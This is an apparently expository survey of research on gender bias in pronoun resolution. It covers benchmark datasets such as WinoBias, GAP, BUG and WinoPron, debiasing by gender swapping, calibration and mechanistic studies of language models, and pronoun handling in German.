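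Lu and colleagues had kept the names, which supports the view that removing names caused most of the loss in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. To avoid turning "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth", they left a gendered word unchanged if it referred to someone the document also named. Their word list has some odd pairs, such as "governor" with "matron" and "tutors" with "governesses", so a swapped sentence sometimes differs in more than gender. They also tracked the bias during training and saw it grow as the system's error on its training task fell. One would expect this if gender associations help a system fit the original documents.

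The remedy also works on a newer design. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, trained a coreference system built on RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. With both sentence types pooled, its WinoBias gap was 6.6 points without treatment, 7.3 with names replaced, 2.3 with swapping and 2.4 with both, so the reduction evidently came entirely from swapping.

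They then checked whether the bias was gone. They froze the swapped model's RoBERTa component and retrained only the layers that make the final decision, using the original OntoNotes documents. The gap rose from 2.3 to 3.7 points, still well below the 6.1 of an untreated model that went through the same procedure. Most of the improvement was therefore in the model's internal representation of the text, but some was in the final layers and was lost when they were retrained.

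Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, went further back, to the general text a language model first learns from. They used two sizes of OLMo 2, a model whose developers have published its training data and intermediate versions. They chose WinoBias pairs where the model answered the pro-stereotypical sentence correctly and the anti-stereotypical one wrongly. They then found training documents that mentioned those occupations, changed the pronouns that matched the stereotype to the other gender, and repeated a short stretch of training with the rest of the data and its order unchanged. The gap between the two kinds of sentence narrowed in both models, for mostly male and mostly female jobs alike. It narrowed more in the smaller model, which had been more biased.

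This is good evidence of cause and effect, since little besides the pronouns had changed. The pronouns only had to appear in the same document as the worker, whether or not they referred to the worker. Nadkarni and colleagues do not claim to have found the only cause, and some of the gap remained. Their intervention is stronger than Zhao and colleagues' swapping because it reverses the association in the selected documents, whereas swapping only balances it.

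### Ordinary documents with the genders exchanged

WinoBias sentences are deliberately difficult, so Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the bias matters in ordinary text. They applied their swapping rules to the whole OntoNotes development set and compared each system's F1 on the original and swapped versions, with codes in place of names in both. They used the whole set because it had too few documents about women to give a reliable score on those alone.

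The neural system scored 66.4 on the original documents and 65.9 on the swapped ones, which the researchers do not regard as a significant loss. The feature-based system fell from 61.3 to 60.3. Mistakes in the swapping may have caused part of this small drop. Systems trained with only the names replaced had the same scores on the original documents, but the neural one had a Type 1 gap of more than 20 points on WinoBias.

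Zhao and colleagues conclude that systems often ignore gender associations when other evidence is strong enough. A full document can provide plenty of such evidence, such as repeated mentions of the same person or a pronoun with only one plausible candidate nearby. The result fits the hypothesis that gender associations matter most when other evidence is weak.

The check is not very sensitive, however, because F1 on OntoNotes covers all the links in a document, including those between mentions of companies, places and events. Only some of the links connect a gendered pronoun to a person with a job title. A system could make many more mistakes about female managers in the swapped version and still lose only a fraction of a point overall. Scoring only the links between gendered pronouns and people would be more informative.

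### What a gap of zero can hide

As with Winogender, a system can pass WinoBias and still be biased, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The test covers only 40 occupations and, unlike Winogender, has no sentences with singular "they".

Each half of the test also mixes male and female pronouns, so its score can hide a male default. A system that resolved every "he" correctly and every "she" wrongly would have a stereotype gap of zero, like the always-masculine program in the made-up translation test. Zhao and colleagues do not report separate scores for the two pronouns, so their results cannot show whether the retrained systems still handled "he" better than "she".

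Lu and colleagues showed that this is a real possibility when they measured Clark and Manning's neural system, the one in the Winogender test. Before any debiasing, the score for linking a job to a pronoun differed between "he" and "she" by 2.95 on average, ignoring direction. With differences favoring "he" counted as positive and those favoring "she" as negative, the average was still 2.74. Opposite preferences cancel out in this second average, so the system must have preferred "he" for nearly all the jobs, or had much stronger preferences for "he" than for "she". After swapping, the average was 0.93 ignoring direction and 0.07 counting it, so the general preference for "he" had almost disappeared. Also debiasing the word vectors after training overcorrected, and the system then favored "she" by 2.03.

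Swapping did not have this effect on BERT, a language model. De Vassimon Manela and colleagues trained it further on OntoNotes, with names replaced and swapped copies added. They then hid the pronoun in WinoBias Type 2 sentences and had BERT choose between male and female. For male pronouns, its F1 was 64.7 on pro-stereotypical sentences and 64.5 on anti-stereotypical ones. For female pronouns, it was 14.8 on both. By the paper's own formulas, the average stereotype gap is 0.1 points and the average gender gap is 49.8. The paper's table and discussion reverse these two results and present the male preference as the bias that swapping removed. The same training without swapped copies gives a stereotype gap of 7.9 points and a gender gap of 57.2, so swapping removed nearly all of the stereotype gap but left most of the preference for male pronouns.

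## Pronouns in real text, and whether the template tests measure the right thing

The sentences in Winogender and WinoBias come from templates, sentence frames in which researchers change only the pronoun. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose challenging templates, so one could object that the tests show a bias ordinary text would not bring out. Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, add that invented sentences differ from the text systems are trained on, and that unfamiliar wording may push a system toward whatever is most common in its training data. Zhao and colleagues also tested ordinary documents, but that test was not sensitive enough to answer the objection. Later researchers tested systems on pronouns from encyclopedia articles, medical papers and novels, while others checked the template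 sentences for faults.

### Ambiguous pronouns on Wikipedia

*Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018) introduces a dataset of Wikipedia passages in which a pronoun could refer to either of two named people of the same gender. In one, a curler named Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's team and moves back to the town "where she had spent her junior days". "She" refers to Fujisawa, but both curlers are women, so gender doesn't help in choosing between them.

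The search found nine passages with a masculine pronoun for every one with a feminine pronoun, so the researchers sampled the feminine ones more heavily until the numbers were equal. Three workers judged each passage, and at least two agreed 98 percent of the time. The final collection, called GAP, has 4,454 passages with two names each, or 8,908 pronoun-name pairs.

Since GAP uses names and not job titles, it can show a gender gap but not a stereotype gap. F1 on the development set was as follows, in percent:

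| Program | Masculine | Feminine | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford rule-based system | 55.4 | 45.5 | 9.9 |
| University of Washington neural system | 67.2 | 62.2 | 5.0 |
| Picks a name at random | 43.6 | 39.3 | 4.3 |
| Matches grammatical roles | 67.1 | 63.1 | 4.0 |

Two other existing systems had gaps of 7.2 and 8.5 points. Webster and colleagues wrote the random and role-matching programs for comparison. Role matching links a subject pronoun to the nearest name that is also a subject, and treats objects the same way. Neither program takes gender into account, yet both did better on masculine pronouns, so the feminine passages must be harder, probably because they contain more names of other people. When the programs had to choose between only the two marked names, role matching scored 69.3 on masculine pronouns and 69.2 on feminine ones.

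By this comparison, the neural system's gap is hardly larger than that of a rule that ignores gender. In *The Gap on GAP*, Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2020) therefore tested how much of the gap in real systems comes from the passages. They marked every personal name in the test set by hand and found an average of 6.30 in feminine passages and 5.55 in masculine ones. The correct name was also further from the pronoun in feminine passages, with more names in between.

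To correct for this, Kocijan and colleagues weighted the passages so that, for example, masculine passages with exactly five names count for as much in total as feminine ones with exactly five. The weights also balance the passages by the position of the right name. They measured bias as accuracy on feminine passages divided by accuracy on masculine ones. A program that picks names at random cannot be biased, and the weights correctly raised its ratio from 0.85 to 1.00.

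For most of the 16 coreference systems they tested, however, the weights made little difference. The most accurate system used SpanBERT, a language model related to BERT. Its F1 was 87.7, compared with 64.0 for the University of Washington system in 2018, but its ratio was 0.94 without weights and 0.93 with them. Extra names evidently do far more harm to a program that guesses than to one that usually finds the right person. The gender gap in these systems therefore does not come from the two differences that Kocijan and colleagues corrected.

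It also did not disappear as accuracy improved. Some less accurate systems had ratios close to 1, including a BERT system trained on GAP's balanced passages. That training raised its ratio from 0.86 to 0.97 and its F1 from 50.0 to 75.2. The balance of genders may have helped, but the training passages were also the same kind as the test passages.

### The same passage with the genders exchanged

Weights can correct only for differences that researchers have thought of. Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-GAP*, instead compared each passage with altered copies of itself. They took 1,002 passages from fiction, each with two male and two female names, and made three more versions of each. In one, the two male names are swapped with each other, and so are the two female names. In the other two, male names are swapped with female names, and the pronouns and words like "lady" change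 to match. They used fiction because swapping the genders of real people would often contradict known facts.

SpanBERT was 5.3 points more accurate on masculine pronouns in GAP, but 3.2 points more accurate on feminine ones in the original fiction passages. With all four versions of each passage included, it was 1.9 points more accurate on masculine pronouns. This 1.9-point difference is the best estimate of the effect of gender, because men and women appear in the same situations across the four versions. It is statistically significant but much smaller than the difference in GAP.

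Errors in opposite directions cancel out in such averages, so Xie and colleagues also counted how often swapping the genders changed whether an answer was right. Because a new name can also change an answer, they subtracted the rate of such changes when names were swapped within a gender. For SpanBERT, the rate was 7.5 percent for swaps between genders and 6.0 percent for swaps within a gender, so most of the instability came from the names. For the larger of two BERT models, the difference between the rates was 2.3 points and statistically significant, although its ordinary gender gap was only 0.5 points and not significant.

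They also tried gender swapping as a remedy. Replacing names with codes, as Zhao and colleagues had done, left SpanBERT's difference almost unchanged, at 1.45 points. Exchanging male and female names in the training data reduced it to 0.15, probably because training on codes doesn't change what the system associates with the names themselves.

### Job titles in real sentences

Levy and colleagues looked for real sentences that would test stereotypes about jobs. They studied the sentences in Winogender and WinoBias and wrote 14 grammatical patterns that link a job title to a pronoun. One pattern matches phrases such as "an officer who distinguished himself". They searched Wikipedia, abstracts of medical research and papers on Covid-19 for matches that contained one of 183 occupations. The resulting dataset, BUG, has 108,419 sentences. They used US census figures to label each sentence as stereotypical,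 anti-stereotypical or neutral.

People checked about 1,700 of the sentences and found 85 percent correctly marked. Most mistakes came from patterns that do not determine whom the pronoun refers to. For instance, in a sentence about a physician "who respects her autonomy", "her" refers to the patient. Others came from ambiguous sentences, such as one about a ship's captain ordering "her crew" to leave, where "her" could refer to the ship.

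On the checked sentences, a coreference system using SpanBERT was right 65.1 percent of the time, with a gender gap of 10.2 points and a stereotype gap of 6.0. Levy and colleagues then trained it further on BUG's 29,877 anti-stereotypical sentences. The gender gap fell to 5.8 points and the stereotype gap to 2.9, while accuracy fell by one point.

They note that 6.0 is well below the 13.5 points that Zhao and colleagues measured on Type 2 sentences with an older neural system, and suggest that SpanBERT's larger size may explain the difference. A later comparison points to the type of sentence instead. Lior and Stanovsky (2023), in *Comparing Humans and Models on a Similar Scale*, tested SpanBERT on both types and found a stereotype gap of 13.1 points on template sentences but only 2.2 on a sample from BUG. The objection to the templates is therefore partly right, since they produce a much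 larger gap than real sentences do.

But real sentences can also make a bias harder to detect. SpanBERT's accuracy was about 80 percent on the templates and 61 percent on the BUG sample, and many mistakes made for other reasons leave less room for a bias to show. Levy and colleagues found that as the distance between job title and pronoun grew, accuracy fell toward chance for both stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, and the difference between them shrank. This complicates the idea that programs rely on stereotypes when evidence is weak, because with very weak evidence SpanBERT seems to have done little better than guess.

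The gaps were larger in translation. Levy and colleagues tested three publicly available translation systems from English into eight languages, including Arabic, German, Spanish and Russian. Every combination of system and language had a gender gap, from 14.8 to 55.2 points, and a stereotype gap, from 12.4 to 24.3 points. The stereotype gap grew with the number of pronouns in the sentence, which fits the hypothesis better than the coreference result does.

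A good deal of these stereotype gaps may come from systems defaulting to the masculine. BUG has about three masculine pronouns for every feminine one, so a translator that always chose the masculine would be right about 76 percent of the time. It would also appear to follow stereotypes, because mostly male jobs are about twice as common in BUG as mostly female ones, which gives the stereotypical sentences a larger share of masculine pronouns than the anti-stereotypical ones. If the overall share of masculine pronouns also holds among sentences with a stereotype label, this translator would have a stereotype gap of roughly 20 points, within the range of the real systems. Levy and colleagues also published a subset balanced by pronoun and by stereotype, which is better suited to separating male default from stereotyping.

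### Faults in the template sentences

Real text is uneven, but hand-written sentences also have problems. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) checked all 120 Winogender templates and a random sample of WinoBias sentences for anything that made it unclear what a sentence was testing. They found no such problem in 58 percent of the Winogender templates, 38 percent of the sampled WinoBias sentences whose pronoun can be resolved from grammar (Type 2), and 22 percent of those that require knowledge of the world (Type 1).

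Some faults are simple mistakes. In one WinoBias sentence, a supervisor berates an accountant "for his poor behavior", and the answer key wrongly links "his" to the supervisor. Mistakes like this add noise but cannot create a bias by themselves, because the same sentence appears with "he" and "she" forms, and a system that ignored gender would be marked wrong on both.

Correcting the simple mistakes would raise the share of sound items to only 59, 48 and 28 percent. Most of the remaining problems concern what the sentences say about gender. In another WinoBias sentence, a laborer persuades a clerk to give up "because she was stronger". A system that links "she" to the clerk may associate laborers with men, or strength with men, or both. The error still shows a gender bias, but not necessarily one about occupations. Winogender has a similar problem when the second person, who is supposed to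 have no gender association, is a "homeowner".

Neither kind of fault explains why systems answer differently when only the pronoun changes. The criticism mainly affects how the result should be described, because a score from these tests combines the effects of several stereotypes, not just the one about jobs.

### Repairing Winogender

*WinoPron* (2024) attempts to repair the Winogender sentences. It reports that some pairs were not parallel. In one, a counselor discloses something to a patient, and then the patient discloses something to the counselor. The pronoun refers to the subject both times, so a program that always picked the subject would get both right without using the endings. The paper also reports that 17 percent of the templates had to change for "they", because "he was" becomes "they were".

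The largest imbalance was in grammatical case. Of the 120 original templates, 89 use forms like "he" and "she", 27 use possessives like "his", and only 4 use the object forms "him" and "her". The new set has 120 templates for each case and adds "xe", one of several newer pronouns that some nonbinary people use. It contains 1,440 sentences in total. An independent annotator found that 98.2 percent of the templates had a single, correct answer.

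All nine models tested scored lower on the new sentences, by 10 points on average. The repairs probably explain only part of the drop. The new set also has more object pronouns, which every model did worse on, and includes a pronoun that was rare in older systems' training data. Object pronouns may be harder partly because "him" is about half as common as "he" or "his" in large training collections.

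The paper also changed how bias was measured, because counting every wrong answer cannot distinguish a biased system from a poor one. It considered only pairs of sentences that a system had resolved correctly with at least one pronoun, and counted a bias when the system failed on the same pair with another. SpanBERT still showed biases by this stricter measure. Its larger version avoided linking "he", "him" and "his" to a secretary, and "she" to a plumber.

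But many of the biases did not carry over from one form of a pronoun to another. In both versions of SpanBERT, the occupations affected for "she" did not overlap with those affected for the object form "her". The smaller version linked "them" to a manager too readily but "their" not readily enough. The two versions also shared few affected occupations, although they were trained on the same data. Each occupation has only one set of sentences, so some of these differences may come from the wording of a particular sentence. A single result about plumbers or managers is therefore weak evidence of what a system has learned about that job.

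### Systems and data that assume two genders

Nearly all the tests so far compare "he" with "she". In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Cao and Daumé (2019) criticize the assumptions behind this comparison, which are that there are two genders, that a person's gender never changes and that it always matches the words used for that person. They distinguish several kinds of gender that researchers often treat as one. The word "mother" has a gender even when it refers to no particular mother. A pronoun expresses a gender when it refers to someone. Social gender is the gender people assume a nurse or a librarian has when they know nothing else about the person. These don't always match one another, and none of them establishes how a person identifies.

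These assumptions can cause practical errors. A program that extracts work experience from résumés may treat an applicant who has changed pronouns as two people and omit some of their jobs. A search engine that counts mentions of a person may rank pages too low if they are about someone who uses "xe".

Cao and Daumé built two datasets to study the problem. The first, GICoref, contains texts by and about transgender people, with the references marked, so that researchers can test systems on pronouns that OntoNotes and GAP hardly cover. The second, MAP, is for studying the people who label training data. It resembles GAP, but the two names in a passage may differ in gender. Cao and Daumé removed gender cues one kind at a time, replacing first names with initials, "sister" with "sibling" and "she" with "they", and deleting titles such as "Mrs." Comparing answers with and without a cue shows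 how much annotators depend on it.

Adding pronouns to a test partly fixes it, by revealing failures that a test with only "he" and "she" would miss. In *WinoPron*, two leading systems built specifically for coreference did well on "he" and "she", but were close to chance on singular "they" and far below chance on "xe".

### People and programs on the same sentences

Human readers provide another way to check a test, because a gap that people also show may come from the sentences. Lior and Stanovsky recruited 33 people on Mechanical Turk and measured how fast each of them read. They then showed each sentence for 75, 50 or 25 percent of that person's normal reading time, removed it and asked a question such as "What is the gender of the cashier?" Half the questions were about other things, so that participants would not concentrate on pronouns. Accuracy in percent was as follows (one gap differs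 by 0.1 because of rounding):

| | Templates, pro-stereotypical | Templates, anti-stereotypical | Gap | BUG, pro-stereotypical | BUG, anti-stereotypical | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 75% of reading time | 89.8 | 89.7 | 0.1 | 87.8 | 82.8 | 5.0 |
| People, 50% | 88.8 | 87.6 | 1.2 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 6.5 |
| People, 25% | 78.7 | 78.5 | 0.2 | 82.6 | 75.7 | 6.9 |
| SpanBERT | 86.5 | 73.4 | 13.1 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 2.2 |
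| s2e, another coreference system | 91.3 | 77.7 | 13.6 | 61.7 | 59.3 | 2.4 |

People were almost equally accurate on the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical template sentences, even when they had so little time that their accuracy fell by 11 points. The programs' accuracy gaps of about 13 points therefore cannot come from a flaw in the templates that makes the anti-stereotypical sentences harder in themselves.

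On BUG, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was larger for people than for the programs. People may have relied more on stereotypes, or the anti-stereotypical sentences may be harder for other reasons, since the two sets contain different sentences about different people. Swapping the genders, as Xie and colleagues did, would help separate these explanations.

Lior and Stanovsky also ran a self-paced reading experiment in which participants built a sentence by choosing each next word from two options. The time they took to choose the pronoun showed how much they expected it. The researchers left out sentences where the pronoun came before readers could know whom it meant, such as one in which a sheriff questions a housekeeper "as she". They report gender bias in this experiment too. However, response times measure a quick expectation, and a reader who hesitates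 over "she" may still understand the sentence correctly.

They conclude that the programs' biases resemble the decisions of people with limited attention. The BUG results are compatible with this, but the template results are not, because hurried readers made many mistakes on the templates without favoring the stereotype.

A human baseline can show that a sentence has a clear answer and that its wording does not favor one gender. If people show the same bias as a program, that does not make the program's bias acceptable. A hurried reader can go back and check, but a program may repeat the same mistake in every document it processes.

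### The findings of 2018 after these corrections

The main finding of 2018, that changing only the gender of a pronoun can change a system's answer, has held up on repaired templates and on real passages with the genders exchanged. Systems still tend to do better on men, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the text, and SpanBERT did better on women in unaltered fiction. The large stereotype gaps are real for the sentences used to measure them, but they are a poor guide to how often a system will make such errors in ordinary writing.

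Rudinger and colleagues' correlation between a system's preferences and the share of women in each job needs the most caution. The *WinoPron* results suggest that a different handful of sentences could have given each job a different score. A trend across 60 jobs can hold even if many of the individual scores are wrong, so the trend is more credible than the result for any one job.

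## Pronoun resolution in large language models

The systems that Rudinger, Zhao and their colleagues tested in 2018 performed only coreference resolution. A large language model, which learns to predict the next word from huge amounts of text, has no separate step for it. The model has to keep track of who "she" refers to whenever it summarizes or rewrites a document, and it can also answer questions about a pronoun. Researchers have reused the WinoBias and Winogender sentences to test language models, but they had to change the task.

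### Hiding the pronoun or asking about it

De Vassimon Manela and colleagues tested BERT and related models by hiding the pronoun in a sentence and comparing the probabilities each model gave to "he" and "she". This method shows which pronoun a model rates as more likely near a job title, but not whether the model can identify who the pronoun refers to. The pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical versions of a WinoBias sentence differ only in the pronoun, so they are identical once it is hidden, and a model that gets one version right must get the other wrong.

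The other method is to leave the pronoun in and ask the model whom it refers to. In *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026) gave models a WinoBias sentence and listed the two people in it as options A and B. Because models sometimes favor an option for its position in the list, the researchers asked every question in both orders and collected five answers for each order, or ten per sentence. The models also wrote out their reasoning, which the older coreference systems could not do.

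### Stereotype and skew

De Vassimon Manela and colleagues proposed two measures to separate stereotyping from a general preference for one gender. Let M be the F1 for male pronouns and W the F1 for female pronouns, each calculated separately on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Then

stereotype = ½ × (|M_pro − M_anti| + |W_pro − W_anti|)

skew = ½ × (|M_pro − W_pro| + |M_anti − W_anti|).

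The first formula compares the two kinds of sentence within each gender, and the second compares the genders within each kind of sentence. Two models from the paper show how far the measures can diverge:

| Model | M_pro | M_anti | W_pro | W_anti | Stereotype | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.9 | 27.0 | 69.0 | 39.3 | 32.8 | 9.2 |
| DistilBERT | 64.9 | 67.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 61.2 |

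RoBERTa's F1 was lower on anti-stereotypical sentences than on pro-stereotypical ones, by 35.9 points for male pronouns and 29.7 for female pronouns. The average of these, 32.8, is its stereotype score. Its F1 also differed between male and female pronouns, by 6.1 points on one type of sentence and 12.3 on the other, and the average of these, 9.2, is its skew. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT, chose a male pronoun almost every time. A model that always did so would have a skew of about 67 and a stereotype score of zero.

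The formulas take absolute values, so a skew score doesn't show whether a model skews toward male or female pronouns. RoBERTa skewed toward female pronouns, while every other model in the comparison skewed toward male ones.

Among the six models that the researchers tested without further training, those with more skew tended to stereotype less, and the researchers suggest that there may be a trade-off. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because a model that chooses "he" for nearly every job rarely chooses "she" even for a receptionist. The researchers also tried to reduce skew by dividing each pronoun's probability by its probability in the same sentence with both jobs hidden. This lowered RoBERTa's stereotype score from 32.8 to 12.9 but raised its skew from 9.2 to 46.6.

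After training on gender-swapped documents, BERT chose a female pronoun in 28 percent of sentences that portrayed a person as incompetent, 28 percent of neutral ones, and 14 percent of those that portrayed the person as competent. Every job in these sentences had been replaced with the word "person". Before this training, the shares were all between 12 and 16 percent. Swapping seems to have increased the use of female pronouns mainly in sentences that did not portray the person as competent. This result is tentative because the four people who judged competence agreed only moderately.

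### Male defaults and misplaced confidence

These models are now several years old, but strong male defaults also appear in newer ones. To score how well six models' confidence matched their accuracy, *The Confidence Trap* sorts their answers into bins by confidence and calculates the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n the total. If a model is 80 percent confident in a group of answers and 80 percent of them are right, that group adds nothing to the error.

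Annotators marked which gender each WinoBias sentence stereotypically suggests, and a model's answer counts as right if it matches their judgment. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024, had an error of 0.067 on sentences marked male and 0.895 on those marked female. A model that chose "he" with near certainty in almost every sentence would produce similar numbers and match the annotators about half the time. Gemma matched them in 50.9 percent of cases. A model that followed stereotypes would have matched them much more often, so Gemma's fault in this test is a male default.

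The other five models also had larger errors on the sentences marked female than on those marked male, though the gap was smaller. On another set of sentences, where the pronoun comes last, three of the six models had larger errors on those marked male, so the pattern depends partly on the wording.

The paper also tests adjusting the models' probabilities after training, using sentences set aside for this. The adjustment cut calibration error to about a third, and Gemma's confidence fell to around 50 percent. According to the paper, such an adjustment does not remove bias and only brings the models' stated confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

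### Five models on WinoBias

In October 2026, Marcuzzi and colleagues published results for five models whose parameters anyone can download. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The figures are accuracy in percent on ordinary, correct English:

| Model | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 59.8 | 29.2 |
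| Mistral 3.2 24B | 94.7 | 78.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.7 | 70.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 95.3 | 83.9 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 96.7 | 90.0 | 6.7 |

The 14B gap differs by 0.1 because of rounding. Among the Qwen models, the gap shrinks by two thirds from the smallest to the largest. Most of the improvement came from anti-stereotypical sentences, where accuracy rose by 19 points, compared with 6 points on pro-stereotypical ones. The smallest model already had little room to improve on pro-stereotypical sentences, where the stereotype points to the right person.

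Comparing Llama's gap of 29.2 points with the 26.6 that Zhao and colleagues measured for their neural system on Type 1 sentences in 2018 would be misleading, because the language models' gaps are differences in accuracy and the 2018 gaps are differences in F1. A coreference system had to find the people in the sentence by itself and could leave a pronoun unlinked. The language models had to choose between two people named in the question, so blind guessing would be right half the time.

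A made-up example shows how forcing a system to choose can change the measured gap. Suppose a coreference system sees 100 pro-stereotypical sentences, links 80 pronouns and gets 70 right. Its precision is 87.5 percent, its recall 70 percent and its F1 77.8. On 100 anti-stereotypical sentences, it links 60 pronouns and gets 40 right, for an F1 of 50. The gap is 27.8 points. If the same system has to choose every time, and half its guesses are right where it previously made no link, it gets 80 and 60 percent right. The gap falls to 20 points, although the system has not changed.

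Zhao and colleagues also reported the two types of sentence separately, while Marcuzzi and colleagues give one gap per model. Language models may also have memorized the sentences. The new gaps can be compared with one another, but they cannot be used to measure the field's progress over eight years.

### When the English contains mistakes

The main purpose of the experiment was to find out what happens when a text contains the kinds of mistakes that learners of English make. Marcuzzi and colleagues wrote a program that adds errors in articles and similar words, prepositions, verbs and spelling, in proportions taken from collections of learners' writing. It never alters gendered words or the names of the occupations, and both versions of a sentence pair get exactly the same errors. In real learners' writing, 10 to 20 percent of words typically contain a mistake. The researchers went up to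 30 percent, with these results:

| Model | Gap without errors | Gap at 30% errors | Accuracy lost, pro-stereotypical | Accuracy lost, anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 34.4 | 4.1 | 9.3 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 16.0 | 22.2 | 4.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.0 | 22.9 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 11.5 | 16.7 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 6.7 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 11.3 |

Every model lost accuracy on both kinds of sentence, but more on the anti-stereotypical ones. If the errors had simply made the models guess at random more often, the gap would have shrunk.

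In one example, researchers gave Mistral the sentence "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him." In all ten tries, it correctly identified "him" as the housekeeper. The researchers then misspelled "The", inserted a stray "at" and changed "helped" to "help". With "her" in place of "him", Mistral still chose the housekeeper all ten times, so the damaged sentence was still readable. With "him", it chose the carpenter eight times out of ten and gave the explanation that "housekeeper" typically refers to a woman. This explanation agrees with the accuracy figures, which are better evidence because a model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

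This is some of the most direct support so far for the idea that programs fall back on stereotypes when other evidence is weak, because the researchers weakened the evidence themselves and left the pronoun and the jobs unchanged. Preposition errors widened the gap most, and in general the types of error that harmed comprehension most also increased bias most. Errors in the instructions mostly had no such effect. When both the instructions and the sentence contained errors, the gap was often slightly smaller than with errors in the sentence alone, perhaps because the models then failed on pro-stereotypical sentences too. Levy and colleagues saw something similar when the pronoun was far from the job title and SpanBERT did little better than guess.

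Marcuzzi and colleagues also trained Llama on sentences with errors, after removing all gender words and WinoBias occupations from the training material. Adding errors to WinoBias then widened the gap less, although the training had taught the model nothing about gender and jobs. They tried this on only one model and did not check their artificial errors against text by real learners, whose English also differs in word order and word choice.

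### Three ways to choose a pronoun

A model's errors don't show what happened inside it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines the inner workings of ten models, using texts like this one. A technician, called "they", is having a bad day, and a customer, called "she", has slept well. The model must then supply the missing pronoun in a sentence where the technician said that ___ "had completed the repair".

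There are three ways to arrive at an answer:

- Binding: the model keeps the technician and "they" together as a unit and retrieves "they", which is correct.
- Recency: it repeats the latest pronoun in the text, which is "she".
- Stereotype: it uses the pronoun it associates with technicians, which is "he".

People make almost no mistakes in this task. In earlier experiments that Trinley and colleagues summarize, adding one sentence about another person cut models' accuracy by 34 percent.

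To find out which of these processes a model uses, the researchers ran it on one text and saved its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They then ran it on a second text, replaced some of the activations with the saved ones, and checked whether the answer changed as one of the three explanations predicted. Because a process such as recency may be spread over many activations, they first used a learning procedure to search for the combination that represented it.

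Inserting activations from one text into another can distinguish between the explanations only if they predict different answers. Suppose the first text calls the technician "she" and mentions nobody else. Binding and recency both predict "she", while the stereotype predicts "he". If inserting some of the first text's activations into the second text produces "he", those activations must carry the stereotype. Trinley and colleagues built three sets of 14,400 examples, each designed to isolate one process in this way.

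Trinley and colleagues found activations for all three processes (recency, binding and stereotype) in each of the six models they searched in this way. Recency was the easiest to separate. In Gemma 2 9B, swapping the recency activations had the predicted effect 99 percent of the time on the set that isolates recency, and never on the set that isolates the stereotype. Binding and stereotype overlapped much more. Trinley and colleagues attribute this to the fact that both connect a pronoun to an occupation, binding through the text and the stereotype through training.

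They then combined the three in a small formula that predicts how likely a model is to choose each pronoun. If binding points to pronoun g, recency to r and the stereotype to s, the score of a pronoun a is

score(a) = w_G·[a = g] + w_R(r)·[a = r] + w_S(s)·[a = s],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w say how strongly each process counts, and a standard conversion turns the scores into probabilities. The similarity between these and the models' actual probabilities was between 0.915 and 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper describes this as accounting for 91 to 99.5 percent of model behavior. It is a similarity between two sets of probabilities, however, and does not mean that the formula predicted that share of individual answers.

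The measure also gives high scores easily. With the stereotype alone, the similarity was still between 0.87 and 0.99. Removing parts of the formula is more informative. Without recency and stereotype, the score for Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 0.915 to 0.700. Removing binding usually changed very little, and for two of the ten models it improved the match. Binding, the process that gives the right answer, thus seems to contribute least to the models' choices in these texts.

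More concrete evidence that the processes compete came from switching off attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Switching off one head that helped Qwen 2.5 7B repeat recent pronouns raised its accuracy on 50 test examples from 46 to 90 percent. But switching off such heads lowered accuracy in other models, so this is not a general remedy.

When a model wrongly uses "he", it may be repeating the last pronoun in the text rather than following a gender stereotype. Trinley and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

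### German gives more clues

German nouns for people usually show the person's gender. A male vet is "der Tierarzt" and a female vet is "die Tierärztin", so every mention of the vet gives a model evidence of the vet's gender. If models rely on stereotypes because other evidence is weak, they should do so less in German. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) introduces a German version of the technician task and tests seven models on it.

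In German, the models used "er" (he) correctly 66.5 percent of the time and "sie" (she) 63.2 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. In English, models had done significantly better with "he". Stereotyping was weak and inconsistent. For example, models too often called hairdressers "him" and stockbrokers "her", roughly the reverse of the stereotypes. The occupations a model got wrong also varied with grammatical case, much as *WinoPron* had found in English.

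But the extra clues did not stop the models from repeating the wrong person's pronoun. The models' pronouns agreed almost perfectly when the text mentioned no one else. Accuracy fell sharply when it mentioned another person, and most of the errors were that person's pronoun. Mewes and colleagues add that even reasoning models performed barely above chance with such distractions in Gautam's 2026 study of English.

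They also tested two newer German pronouns for people who use neither "er" nor "sie". When the text had introduced the pronoun, models reused "xier" about as accurately as the traditional pronouns, but they reused "en" only 23.5 percent of the time. Without an introduction, the models almost never produced either pronoun.

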